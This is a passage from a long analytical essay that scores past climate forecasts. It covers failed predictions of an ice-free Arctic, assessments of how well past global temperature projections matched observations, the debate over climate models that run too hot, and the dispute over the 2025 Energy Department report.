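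Al Gore made the work famous. In his Nobel lecture that week, he cited one study's estimate that the summer ice could be gone in less than 22 years and another, by US Navy researchers, that it could be gone in as little as seven. People who cite the lecture as a failed forecast usually leave out the 22-year estimate, which runs to 2029. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, Gore went further and attributed to Maslowski an estimate of a 75% chance that the Arctic would be ice-free in summer within five to seven years. Maslowski told *The Times* that he would never give so exact a figure, and that he had been talking about nearly ice-free conditions. Gore's forecast period ended in 2016, when Arctic sea ice covered about 4.1 million square kilometres at its summer minimum.

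In *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice* (2012), Maslowski, Clement Kinney and colleagues combined a model of the Arctic Ocean with satellite estimates and fitted a straight line to the autumn ice volume from 1996 to 2007. The line fell by 1,120 cubic kilometres a year. A little under 9,000 cubic kilometres remained in 2007, which would last about eight or nine years at that rate, so they gave 2016, plus or minus three years, as the date the ice would run out.

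The published range is narrower than it should be. They gave a standard deviation of 2,353 cubic kilometres. If that is the scatter of single years around the trend line, the standard error of the trend over a 12-year record is about 200 cubic kilometres a year. Two standard errors either way put the annual loss between about 720 and 1,520 cubic kilometres, and the end of the ice between 2013 and 2019, which is exactly the published range. But that calculation assumes that each year's scatter is independent and that the ice keeps shrinking at a constant rate until it has gone.

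The choice of years mattered even more. In the same model, the volume showed no decline from 1979 to 1996. Over 1979–2004 it fell by 343 cubic kilometres a year, and at that rate the 9,000 cubic kilometres would have lasted until about 2033. Over 1996–2004 alone it fell by 1,636 a year, and at that rate it would have been gone by 2013.

Maslowski and colleagues acknowledged the high uncertainty and called their date a lower bound, meaning the earliest time worth considering. That lower bound has not proved wrong, but it was not very informative. The 2013 date that Maslowski gave the BBC was wrong.

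### Peter Wadhams and the falling curve

Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge physicist who had measured ice from British submarines since the 1970s, was bolder. In evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on the Arctic (2014), he said that the summer volume had fallen from 17,000 cubic kilometres in 1980 to 4,000 in 2013, and that the fall was accelerating. A straight line between those two figures reaches zero in about 2023. An accelerating curve gets there sooner. One simple version is

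$$V(t) = 17{,}000 - 13{,}000 \times 2^{\,t/d}$$

where $V$ is the volume in cubic kilometres, $t$ is the number of years after 2013, and $d$ is the time in which the total loss doubles. The volume reaches zero when $t$ is about $0.39\,d$. If the loss doubles every ten years, the ice is gone in 2017, and if it takes 20 years to double, in 2021. Once three-quarters of the ice has gone, almost any curve that bends downwards will put the end within a few years. The Arctic Methane Emergency Group, a campaign group, used an exponential curve of this kind in evidence to another parliamentary committee in 2012 and got 2015, according to the blog Arctic News.

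Wadhams had a serious argument. The observed ice was disappearing much faster than in the climate models, and he told the Lords, quoting the physicist Richard Feynman, that when a beautiful model disagrees with the data "you must go with the data". He also had a mechanism, in which thin ice melts through completely, open water absorbs more sunlight than ice does, and waves on the open water break up the remaining ice. He could think of nothing that would slow the retreat.

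But he kept changing the date. Carbon Brief's *Do we know when the Arctic will be sea ice free* records that in 2012 he said the ice would be "all gone by 2015". The same year, he predicted a collapse in 2015–16 in an email quoted in Carbon Brief's *Arguing over when the Arctic Ocean will be ice free*. In July 2014 he told the Lords that it could come the next year or the year after. By 2016 he was saying 2017 or 2018, in an interview that scientists reviewed for Science Feedback's *Arctic will be ice free in summer next year*. These forecasts were unconditional and had clear dates, and all of them were wrong, since the minimum never fell below about 4.1 million square kilometres in any of those years.

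### Why the ice stopped falling so fast

Wadhams blamed the collapse partly on weaker ice growth in winter, but his argument left out the fact that thin ice grows faster than thick ice. Sea ice thickens when heat from the water below escapes through it to the cold air, and thin ice lets more heat through. The Austrian physicist Josef Stefan worked out the relationship in the nineteenth century:

$$h^2 = h_0^2 + \frac{2k\,\Delta T}{\rho L}\,t$$

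Here $h_0$ is the thickness in autumn, $h$ is the thickness after time $t$, and $\Delta T$ is the temperature difference between the bottom and the top of the ice. The conductivity of ice is $k$, its density is $\rho$, and $L$ is the heat that water gives up as it freezes. With a difference of 20 °C for six months, ice that is 3 metres thick in autumn gains 0.7 metres, ice that is 1 metre thick gains 1.4, and open water grows a layer of 2.1. Snow on top and warm currents underneath reduce these gains, but thin ice still grows more than thick ice, so winter growth replaces part of the ice lost in a summer of heavy melting.

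Steffen Tietsche and colleagues had tested this in a climate model in 2011. They removed all the ice one summer, and within about two years it had returned to the amount the climate at that time could support. This result suggests that the ice should shrink as the temperature rises instead of collapsing on its own.

Geography also slowed the decline. Rick Thoman, an Alaskan climate specialist, explains in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (2026) that most of the more southerly ice now melts by early September. The remaining ice is largely north of 76°N, where the season of strong sunshine is much shorter.

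Some of the earlier plunge was probably internal variability. Maslowski and colleagues cite research that attributed about a third of the decline in extent to winds, and in 2007 an unusually persistent wind pattern pushed ice away from the western Arctic while clear skies let in more sun. The short records hid how much the ice could vary. Andy Shepherd, who advised the European CryoSat satellite mission, told the Lords that the volume at the end of summer was 10,000 cubic kilometres in 2010, 9,000 in 2011 and 8,000 in 2012. Anyone who extended that line would have expected 7,000 in 2013, but the volume rose to 10,000 again. (Shepherd's figure for 2013 is far above Wadhams's 4,000, which shows how poorly anyone knew the quantity that people were extrapolating.)

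### What climate models said, and the ice in 2026

Few of Maslowski's and Wadhams's colleagues agreed with them. The Met Office told Parliament in 2012 that ice-free summers were unlikely before 2040. In December 2013 a *Guardian* blog said that the US Navy predicted an ice-free summer by 2016. Carbon Brief's *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years’ time?* (2013) reported Maslowski's reply that the prediction was not the Navy's and had not come from his team's new model. Mark Serreze of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) called the date "extremely unlikely", although he thought the summer ice might disappear as early as 2030.

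At the Lords hearing, the ice modeller Danny Feltham contradicted Wadhams. He said climate models projected a reliably ice-free Arctic between 2050 and 2080, meaning five Septembers in a row with less than 1 million square kilometres of ice. A single ice-free September might come much earlier, perhaps in 2030, with the ice recovering afterwards. The two men disagreed partly because they defined "ice-free" differently, but that can't explain a difference of 35 years or more.

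Other researchers tried to correct for the models' slow loss of ice. In 2006 one run of a US climate model produced an Arctic almost free of late-summer ice by 2040, which Haag (2006), in *Arctic clear for summer sailing by 2040*, described as the most rapid decline yet. Muyin Wang and James Overland kept only the models that best matched the observed ice and started them from its recent extent. Their *A sea ice free summer Arctic within 30 years* (2012) gives a date in the 2030s for an ice-free summer. The following year, in *When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?*, they compared three methods: extending the volume trend, assuming several more sudden losses like those of 2007 and 2012, and running climate models.

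| Forecast | Method | Date for a nearly ice-free September | Mark in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maslowski, 2007 | Regional ocean model and recent trend | 2013 | Miss |
| Wadhams, 2012–2016 | Ice volume trend extended | 2015, later moved to 2017 or 2018 | Miss |
| Overland and Wang, 2013 | Ice volume trend extended | 2020 or earlier | Miss |
| Overland and Wang, 2013 | More sudden losses at random times | 2030 ± 10 years | Not yet due |
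| Wang and Overland, 2012 | Best-matching climate models | 2030s | Not yet due |
| US climate model, 2006 | One run of one model | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Feltham, 2014 | Range of climate models | 2050–2080, five years in a row | Not yet due |

All the missed forecasts extended a recent trend. The model-based forecasts have not failed so far, but only because their dates are later, so this is not yet evidence that they are accurate.

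In 2026 Arctic sea ice reached its minimum on 12 September, at 4.60 million square kilometres, more than four times the ice-free threshold. According to NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026), the 20 lowest minimums in the satellite record of nearly 48 years all occurred in the last 20 years. Thoman puts the typical minimum 34% below the average of the early 1980s. He also finds no significant trend since 2007, so critics are right that the decline has stalled for two decades. In 2025 Mark England and colleagues found similar pauses in about one in five climate model runs, even with greenhouse gases rising, so the stall is unusual but doesn't contradict the models.

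The IPCC's 2021 report, still its latest full assessment of the physical science, says that the Arctic will likely be practically ice-free, with less than 1 million square kilometres of sea ice, in at least one September before 2050 in every emissions scenario it considered. Ben Harvey of Britain's National Centre for Atmospheric Science gives the same date in the centre's *Extreme weather in the UK*, and says that he can't rule out 2030. Extending the average rate of decline since the early 1980s in a straight line would now give a misleadingly late date of about 2090.

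### Why the forecasts missed

Extending a short trend was the most damaging mistake, and it produced the Arctic dates and probably Viner's deadline. The method can work for a few years when the trend is steady, but 12 years of ice-volume data were too few to show whether the rate was steady, and the physics of winter ice growth was a reason to think it wasn't.

People have also read worst cases as forecasts. *The Observer* did this with Schwartz and Randall's worst case, and the *Guardian* blog did it with the date that Maslowski and colleagues had called a lower bound. People have also mistaken a deadline for action for the date of a disaster, as they did with Noel Brown's warning about the year 2000. Hansen's ten-year warning could be misread in the same way, as a forecast that the danger itself would arrive in 2016. RealClimate reported that he suggested in December 2005 that there was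 perhaps another ten years to tackle the growth of carbon dioxide emissions before the world was committed to dangerous climate change.

Journalists and politicians also treated one expert's view as the view of the whole field. Wadhams was an authority on ice thickness, which made the mistake easy. But a second specialist, if asked in 2012, would probably have given a date decades later than his. According to Skeptical Science, Lars-Otto Reiersen, who headed the international Arctic monitoring programme, said that most models gave 30 to 40 years and that 2015 was "an extreme".

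The Maldives forecast failed partly because it ignored breakwaters, desalination plants and other adaptation, although the sea also rose more slowly than Shihab expected.

These explanations don't excuse the forecasters. Hansen, Maslowski, Wadhams and Viner were all working scientists, and the first three kept defending early dates or dramatic claims after others had questioned them. Critics can fairly ask why so many of the famous wrong forecasts were too alarming. Part of the reason is that nobody compiles lists of forecasts in which the ice melted too slowly, although the models behind the IPCC's reports produced some.

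Some dramatic warnings also can't be checked yet. About a decade ago, Hansen and colleagues wrote that seas could rise by at least five metres within 50 to 100 years, according to Scientific American's *Fossil Fuels Must Be Phased Out to Avoid Drowned Coastlines*. Most specialists expect much less, but the forecast can't be judged wrong before the second half of the century.

### When the assessments were too cautious

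The models in the IPCC's 2007 report underestimated how fast Arctic summer sea ice was shrinking. Maslowski and colleagues put the models' average trend for 1953–2006 about 30 years behind the observed one. Feltham told the Lords that the sudden loss of 2007 had surprised most scientists, "especially the climate modellers". In September 2012 the ice extent was 49% below its 1979–2000 average. Overland and Wang considered this inconsistent with model studies from a few years earlier, which had projected nearly ice-free summers in 2070 or later.

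Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued in 2013 that this was part of a pattern. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, they reviewed comparisons between IPCC projections and later observations, and found that the assessments had understated important changes more often than overstated them. Sea level was one of their main examples. They blamed the culture of science, which values restraint and scepticism, so that a scientist may lose more credibility with colleagues by raising a false alarm than by understating a danger. In one of their case studies, on the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet, assessors had trouble agreeing on how to treat a large risk that their models couldn't represent.

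The argument fits what happened to the Arctic dates. In 2007 the IPCC said that late-summer ice disappeared almost entirely towards the end of the century in some projections. By 2021 it thought an ice-free September was likely before 2050. The IPCC had moved its date several decades earlier while Wadhams was moving his later.

But Brysse and colleagues chose cases where scientists seemed to be biased towards caution, rather than a random sample of projections, so their study has a milder form of the problem that affects lists of failures. They also published just after the record low of 2012, and the Arctic evidence would look less one-sided now, after 14 more years without a lower minimum. And they were writing mainly about the IPCC's physical science. But the IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts put a "very high" likelihood on Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 or sooner. The date came from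 a campaign group's report, which had relied on a magazine interview with one glaciologist. The IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010, after other glaciologists pointed out that such large masses of ice could not melt so quickly.

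## Scoring past projections of global temperature

Most of the missed dates for an ice-free Arctic came from extending a recent trend, but projections of global average temperature come from models that calculate how much warming a given forcing produces. Many of these projections are now old enough to compare with observed temperatures.

### Seventeen projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, carried out the test that co-author Gavin Schmidt had described on RealClimate. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave a series of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels used to project them. They found 11 papers with 14 projections and added the main projections from the IPCC reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001. They left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main analysis because ten years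 of data were too few to judge it.

They scored only the years after each projection came out. Modellers often test a new model with a hindcast, a run over a period whose outcome they already know, but they may have adjusted the model to fit that outcome. Nobody in 1975 could have adjusted a model to fit the temperatures of 2005. Each test used five temperature records and ran to the end of 2017, or to the last year of the projection if that came earlier.

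The comparison is slightly biased because the models give air temperatures everywhere, whereas the records use water temperatures at sea, which rise a little more slowly. Even a perfect model would therefore seem to warm about 7% too fast.

The first measure is a skill score, which compares a projection's error with the error of a simple rival. The rival here is a forecast of no change. If $b_p$ is the projected trend and $b_o$ the observed one, the score is

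$$S = 1 - \frac{|b_p - b_o|}{|b_o|}$$

A perfect projection scores 1 and a forecast of no change scores 0. If the world warms by 0.20 °C per decade, projections of 0.15 and 0.25 both score 0.75. A projection of 0.40 scores 0, and anything higher does worse than the rival. (The published scores are medians over many combinations of data, so simple arithmetic reproduces them only roughly.)

The second measure allows for wrong assumptions about forcing. It uses the transient climate response (TCR), which is the warming at the time carbon dioxide has doubled after a gradual rise. The world has not yet doubled its carbon dioxide, but the warming and the change in forcing so far imply a value:

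$$\mathrm{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = 3.7\ \text{W/m}^2 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

Here 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, $\Delta T$ is the warming and $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing caused by people. If the planet warms by 0.5 °C while forcing grows by 1 watt per square metre, the implied TCR is 1.85 °C. A model with an assumed increase of 2 watts per square metre and 1 °C of warming would have the same implied TCR. It would predict too much warming because the assumed forcing was too high, even though it had the climate's response to forcing right.

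### The scores

On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with what happened. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% range for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Of the other seven, four overestimated the warming and three underestimated it. After the adjustment for forcing, 14 of the 17 were consistent. The average skill score was 0.69 on both measures, so a typical projection had about a third of the error of a no-change forecast.

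| Projection | Years scored | Skill on temperature | Skill after adjusting for forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1981, Scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
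| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1995–2017 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| IPCC, 2001 | 2001–2017 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The lowest temperature score was 0.19, for Rasool and Schneider, whose model gave too little warming from carbon dioxide.

Adjusting for forcing raised the number of consistent projections from 10 to 14 but did not raise the average skill. Past forcing is not known precisely, so the adjusted comparison has wider ranges, which are more likely to include zero. The skill score of Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection fell from 0.84 to 0.51 after the adjustment, with a range from −0.11 to 0.94, and the projection still counted as consistent. "Consistent" here means only that the data could not show the projection to be wrong.

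The 17 projections also amount to fewer than 17 independent tests. Three came from one 1988 model, two came from one 1981 paper, and several of those from the 1970s took their climate sensitivity from the same early work by Manabe and Wetherald.

### Hansen's 1988 projection

The most disputed projection is the one James Hansen presented to a US Senate committee in June 1988. He and his colleagues had run their model with three scenarios. They expected the emissions in Scenario A to eventually prove too high, called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible", and assumed drastic cuts in Scenario C.

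Scenario B projected warming 54% faster than the real world experienced between 1988 and 2017. That implies a skill score of about 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, close to the published 0.48. But its forcing also grew 27% too fast, mainly because Hansen's team overestimated future methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases that includes the refrigerants restricted under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Dividing the warming ratio by the forcing ratio gives 1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21, so the model produced about 21% too much warming per watt of forcing. The adjusted score is therefore 1 − 0.21 = 0.79, which matches the published figure.

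For Scenario A, the same calculation makes the model appear to respond too weakly. Its temperature score of 0.38 corresponds to an overshoot of 62%, and its forcing grew 97% too fast, so the ratio is 1.62 / 1.97 = 0.82. In Scenario C, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000 while the planet keeps warming from earlier emissions, which makes the response look far too strong. These results conflict even though they come from the same model. Implied TCR works well only when the assumed forcing grows at roughly the real rate, because the ocean takes time to warm. Scenario B comes closest to the real rate, so 21% is the best of the three estimates.

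The adjustment removes the error that came from Hansen's team guessing future emissions, which was slightly more than half of the total, and leaves an error of 21%. It doesn't help anyone who used the forecast. An engineer who relied on Scenario B in 1988 would have expected about 0.8 °C of warming by 2017, but the world warmed by a little over 0.5 °C. Predicting the temperature correctly requires the right forcing as well as the right physics. The score for the forecast as Hansen delivered it is therefore 0.48, while the 0.79 indicates how much to trust the model's response to a forcing that someone else supplies.

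Even the 27% is uncertain, because it depends on how much aerosols have cooled the planet. If Hansen is right that most researchers underestimate how much that cooling grew before 2005, real forcing grew more slowly than they think. Scenario B's emissions would then look less accurate, and its physics more accurate.

Recent heat has improved the forecast's record. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives an observed trend of 0.23 °C per decade from 1984, against 0.35 for Scenario A, 0.29 for B and 0.15 for C. Scenario B's overshoot shrinks to 26% and its score rises to about 0.74. Some of the improvement is luck, because the period starts four years before publication and ends with three exceptionally hot years. Scenario B also left out the decline in aerosol pollution, which has probably contributed to the recent warming.

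In 1990 the IPCC estimated that under its business-as-usual scenario the world would be about 1 °C warmer by 2025 than in 1990, the forecast that Javier had marked as failed eight years early. Hausfather (2025), in *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research*, puts warming up to 1990 at about 0.7 °C, and Forster and colleagues put warming up to 2025 at 1.39 °C. The world therefore warmed by roughly 0.7 °C between 1990 and 2025, so the IPCC's central estimate was about 45% too high and scores 0.55. The actual warming was at the very bottom of the IPCC's range, which began at 0.2 °C per decade. Much of the overestimate came from forcing, which by 2017 had grown 55% faster in the projection than in reality.

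### Right for the wrong reasons

The 1970s models scored well on temperature partly because two errors cancelled. The models ignored the ocean's delaying effect and assumed that the surface responds to forcing immediately, so they predicted too much warming per watt. But most of them counted only carbon dioxide, leaving out methane and other gases, so they underestimated the total forcing. Hausfather and colleagues point out both errors themselves.

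Nic Lewis, a British independent researcher, estimated in a comment on Canadian economist Ross McKitrick's critique of the paper that total forcing has grown more than 50% faster since 1970 than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. A model that included only carbon dioxide and still matched the observed warming must therefore have overstated the climate's response by a similar amount.

Wallace Broecker, whose 1975 forecast scored 0.85 on temperature, reached a similar verdict on his own work in a 2017 paper, "When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons". Later evidence did not support the natural cycle he had relied on.

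The seven projections from the 1970s have an average score of 0.72 on temperature and 0.62 after the adjustment. The adjusted score is a better measure of how good the models were.

McKitrick makes a broader version of the same objection. The 1970s were unusually cold, and he cites research suggesting that a natural upswing contributed to the warming between then and about 2008. A model that attributed all of that warming to greenhouse gases would match it only if its sensitivity were too high. The worry was reasonable when he raised it, but such an upswing should have faded or reversed after 2008, and warming has been faster since. Natural variability may have improved the models' scores in the 1980s and 1990s, but it does not explain well why the match has lasted into the 2020s.

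### McKitrick's two statistical objections

McKitrick also argues that volcanoes and El Niño made Hansen's projections look more accurate. Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet in 1992, near the start of the period, which makes the trend to 2017 steeper. When he removed the effects of eruptions and El Niño from one temperature record, the observed trend fell from 0.20 to 0.15 °C per decade. Scenario B's trend of 0.28 °C per decade was nearly twice the adjusted trend, and only Scenario C matched it.

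McKitrick is right that Pinatubo steepened the trend, but his correction is probably too large. He estimated the effects of eruptions and El Niño without allowing for a long-term trend at the same time, so he may have attributed some of the real warming to the recovery from Pinatubo. Hansen's Scenarios B and C also included invented eruptions, so removing eruptions only from the observations is not a like-for-like comparison. By McKitrick's own test, the raw and corrected trends did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

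In his other objection, McKitrick asks how 14 of 17 projections could have passed if climate models overstated the TCR by as much as a 2018 study implies. In that study, Lewis and the American climatologist Judith Curry used the warming, forcing and ocean heat uptake since the nineteenth century to estimate the TCR at about 1.3 °C. Climate models of the time averaged about 1.8 °C.

He thinks the test was faulty. Forcing drifts upwards without returning to a fixed line, whereas temperature fluctuates around a trend, so relating the two directly can make the results look more precise than they are. He therefore compared their year-to-year changes instead. The models still did not differ significantly from the observations, but the range for the observed TCR was so wide that it included zero and negative values. He concluded that the records were too short to measure the TCR.

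That method was almost bound to produce such a wide range. Human forcing grows by about 0.04 watts per square metre a year, which warms the planet by roughly 0.02 °C, while the ordinary noise in a single year is about 0.1 °C. Nearly all the information is in the slow rise, and McKitrick acknowledges that his method discards much of it. If he is right that the records are too short, they can't show whether the models are right or wrong. Lewis and Curry avoided the problem by comparing averages more than a century apart.

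The conflict is also smaller than it looks. None of the 17 projections came from the models that Lewis and Curry criticised, and the ranges on implied TCR are wide. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a very likely range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C for the TCR, which includes Lewis and Curry's figure. Lewis later estimated the TCR at 1.25 to 2.0 °C. Five critics of mainstream climate science cite that estimate in *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025), their report for the US Department of Energy, and note that it agrees well with the IPCC's range.

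### Choosing a harder rival

When the world warms, any projection between zero and twice the observed warming is more accurate than a forecast of no change. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong and the astrophysicist Willie Soon nevertheless argued in 2009 that the no-change forecast was the right benchmark and a strong one. They tested it on the British record of global temperature for 1850–2007, predicting from each year that later years would be equally warm. The average error was only 0.18 °C at 20 years ahead and 0.24 °C at 50. They then projected warming of 0.03 °C a year, the rate the IPCC projected in the early 1990s, over the years 1851 to 1975, and got errors more than seven times as large as those of the no-change forecast.

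The second test applies the IPCC's rate under conditions it was not meant for. The rate assumed the rapid growth in greenhouse gases expected after 1990. Between 1851 and 1975, forcing from carbon dioxide grew by less than 0.07 watts per square metre per decade, about a quarter of the rate of growth since 1990. Over the forecast period, 1990 to 2025, the IPCC's central estimate missed by about 0.3 °C, while a no-change forecast would have missed by about 0.7 °C.

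In 2007 Armstrong challenged Al Gore to a $10,000 bet on global temperature over the next ten years. Armstrong would forecast no change, and Gore could choose the forecast of any climate model. Gore declined, saying he did not bet, but Armstrong kept score anyway, using 0.3 °C of warming per decade as Gore's forecast. Armstrong deserves credit for stating a forecast that could fail, but ten years was too short to test it. If the true trend is 0.2 °C per decade and a ten-year trend has a standard error of 0.11 °C, the measured trend will be closer to zero than to 0.3 °C about one time in three, so Armstrong could easily have won the bet while being wrong about the climate.

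In 2011, Robert Fildes and Nikolaos Kourentzes, who also study forecasting, set a harder test by comparing a forecasting system from the UK's Hadley Centre with several statistical methods that learn from past temperatures. The forecasts ran up to about ten years ahead. The statistical methods did very well, and they recommended combining these methods with climate models. The result is a serious criticism of climate models' forecasts for the next decade, but it is weaker evidence about their forecasts for 30 or 50 years ahead.

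A simple trend line would also have beaten Hansen's projection over a longer period. NASA's current record shows warming of about 0.18 °C per decade from 1970 to 1987. Extending that line in 1988 would have predicted the next 29 years of warming almost exactly, scoring above 0.9 against Scenario B's 0.48. But the method works only with the right starting year. A line from 1940 to 1987 rises by only about 0.04 °C per decade and would have scored about 0.2, and in 1975 a line from 1940 pointed slightly downwards. The temperatures alone didn't show which line to extend. The reason to choose the steeper one was that greenhouse gases were accumulating faster, and the models calculated the warming this would cause.

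### Too much warming above the tropics

The 17 projections were of surface temperature, and the models are less accurate higher in the atmosphere. When tropical oceans warm, rising air carries more water vapour, which releases heat as it condenses. In climate models, the air about 10 kilometres above the tropics therefore warms considerably faster than the surface.

Satellites and weather balloons have measured less warming in the troposphere than climate models simulate. The report by Christy and colleagues cites a comparison by two of its co-authors, McKitrick and John Christy. Every model in the comparison showed more warming than the average of the observations over 1979–2014, in both the lower and the middle troposphere, and both globally and in the tropics. Extending the data to 2024 changed little. *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* (Spencer, 2026) calls the result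 an "epic" failure of the models. Roy Spencer also co-wrote the report, and he produces one of the main satellite records with Christy.

Defenders of the models concede most of the facts. In 2021 the IPCC concluded with medium confidence that models overestimated warming in the upper tropical troposphere by at least 0.1 °C per decade over 1979–2014. Gavin Schmidt wrote on RealClimate the same year that observed trends in the middle troposphere were "very much on the low side" of the models' projections.

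Researchers disagree about the cause. Christy and colleagues think the models are too sensitive because they misrepresent basic feedbacks. Another possible cause is the eastern tropical Pacific, which has cooled slightly in recent decades but warms in most models. Cooler water there reduces the heat that reaches the air above. NOAA's *Confronting climate models with observations* describes a study that found persistent errors in the models' trends for the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean. If the Pacific pattern is internal variability, it will eventually reverse, and the models' long-term warming could still be right. If greenhouse gases are causing it, as Richard Seager and colleagues argued in 2019, the models have a fault, and Christy and colleagues infer that the planet may warm less than expected.

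The cause is still unsettled, but the models score poorly for the tropical troposphere either way. Their good scores at the surface don't show that they get everything else right.

### Models that run too hot

The newest models also have a problem at the surface. Modelling centres around the world run shared experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and the IPCC's 2021 report drew on the CMIP6 generation. Its models have climate sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.7 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, a wider range than in the previous generation. The upper end rose mainly because many centres changed how their models represent clouds.

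In December 2025, Hausfather compared three generations of climate models with observations in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. Since 1970 the average CMIP6 model has warmed about 25% faster than the real world. This is more embarrassing for the modellers than an ordinary missed forecast, because they already knew the forcing up to 2014 and the temperatures almost up to 2020.

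The IPCC based its main temperature projections on several kinds of evidence, which gave lower figures than the plain average of these models. In 2022 Hausfather, Schmidt and others suggested the simpler remedy of keeping only the models with a TCR between 1.4 and 2.2 °C. The remaining models match the warming since 1970 well. But past warming helped determine that range, so the match is not an independent success, and only later years can test the screened models fairly.

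Older models have the opposite problem in recent years:

| Generation | When centres ran the models | Average warming since 1970 | Warming since the 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | About 2004 | About right | Too slow |
| CMIP5 | About 2011 | About 10% too fast | Too slow |
| CMIP6, all models | About 2020 | 23–25% too fast | About right or slightly slow |
| CMIP6, screened | About 2020 | About right | Observations within the range |

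The CMIP3 result is the most useful for judging forecasts because those models used real forcing only up to 2000. In 2021, RealClimate called their match with the surface record "astoundingly on point" but acknowledged that some of it must be luck. Since then, the world has warmed faster than the models projected. The observed trend from the early 2000s to 2025 is higher than in 95% of the CMIP3 runs, and the trend over the last 18 years is higher than in 95% of the CMIP5 runs.

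Hausfather notes that the gap between observations and CMIP5 over 2011–2025 is larger than during the slowdown of 1998–2012, and in the opposite direction. He is cautious about this because 2011 was a La Niña year and 2024 an El Niño year. A team led by climatologist Michael Mann generated 40,000 synthetic simulations and concluded that the record heat of 2024 was consistent with the models once they included El Niño, according to *Science Under Siege*, an article on Mann's website.

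Some researchers now think the IPCC was too quick to discount the hot models. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used the fact that models with more past warming also tend to have a higher TCR. From the warming observed over 1981–2024, they estimated a TCR of about 1.7 °C (range 1.2 to 2.2). But they calculated that internal variability had held temperatures down, especially over 1981–2014, the period used in an earlier study of this kind. They estimated that results based on trends ending in 2014 were about 0.3 °C too low.

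Their second test used satellite measurements of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it sends back to space. Both flows have changed faster since 2001 in models with a high TCR, and the observed changes point to a TCR of about 2.4 °C (range 1.8 to 3.0). Taking the two tests together, they propose a range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C.

No model in the study matched both the temperature trend since 1981 and the satellite trend since 2001, and only one family of models matched both when the two tests covered the same years. The study therefore doesn't establish Aris's claim, in *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say* (2026), that the discarded models "were right". The proposed range may also understate the uncertainty, because it appears to be the overlap between the results of the two tests, and an overlap narrows as two estimates disagree more. Gergana Gyuleva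 herself told Aris that the results needed confirmation from other evidence. Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the correction for natural variability but was not yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good way to grade models.

### The Energy Department's report

Christy and colleagues wrote their report at the request of the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, and had about two months to produce a draft. Wright published the report in July 2025, days before the government announced plans to revoke the scientific finding behind its climate regulations. Christy and colleagues say that climate models generally "run hot", simulating too much warming at the surface and an even larger excess in the atmosphere above.

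That is a fair description of the average CMIP6 model since 1979 and of the tropical troposphere, but not of the whole record. Their surface comparison used all the CMIP6 models, together or grouped by sensitivity, and left out the results for older models, which have warmed too slowly since the early 2000s. They also cited the study by Hausfather and colleagues without reporting its main result, that most of the old projections had done well. Hausfather complained about this omission and said they took a single figure on carbon dioxide levels from the paper's supplement. He said the figure did not even show the emissions scenarios they cited it for.

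In one of Christy and colleagues' examples, the models did fail at a regional scale. All 36 models they checked overestimated summer warming in the Corn Belt of the American Midwest over 1973–2022, so a farmer in Iowa has good reason to distrust those models' local trends. But Christy and colleagues introduce the region as one of the largest mismatches between models and observations, so it can't show how well models do in a typical region.

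More than 85 scientists responded to the report, according to FOX 29's *Dozens of scientists cite errors in Energy Department climate change report* (2025). Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp edited their roughly 450-page reply, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (2025), which accuses Christy and colleagues of quoting selectively and omitting contrary results. Carbon Brief consulted dozens of scientists and counted at least 100 false or misleading statements in the report. Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, dismissed much of the reaction as "whining and posturing" and said that serious, constructive criticism had been scarce.

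In *The Fix Is Still In*, Dessler (2026) wrote on 12 November that one of the report's authors had told him about a revised version that responds to the critics. He called the original "fossil-fuel propaganda" and said scientists would reject a new version unless its authors followed the accepted procedure for answering peer reviewers.

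## Scoring past projections of sea level

Climate models calculate global temperature directly, but scientists project sea level by estimating several contributions and adding them up. A projection can therefore get the total right even if some of its parts are badly wrong. That is a serious problem for a forecast for 2100 if the errors stop cancelling before then.

### What the projections add up

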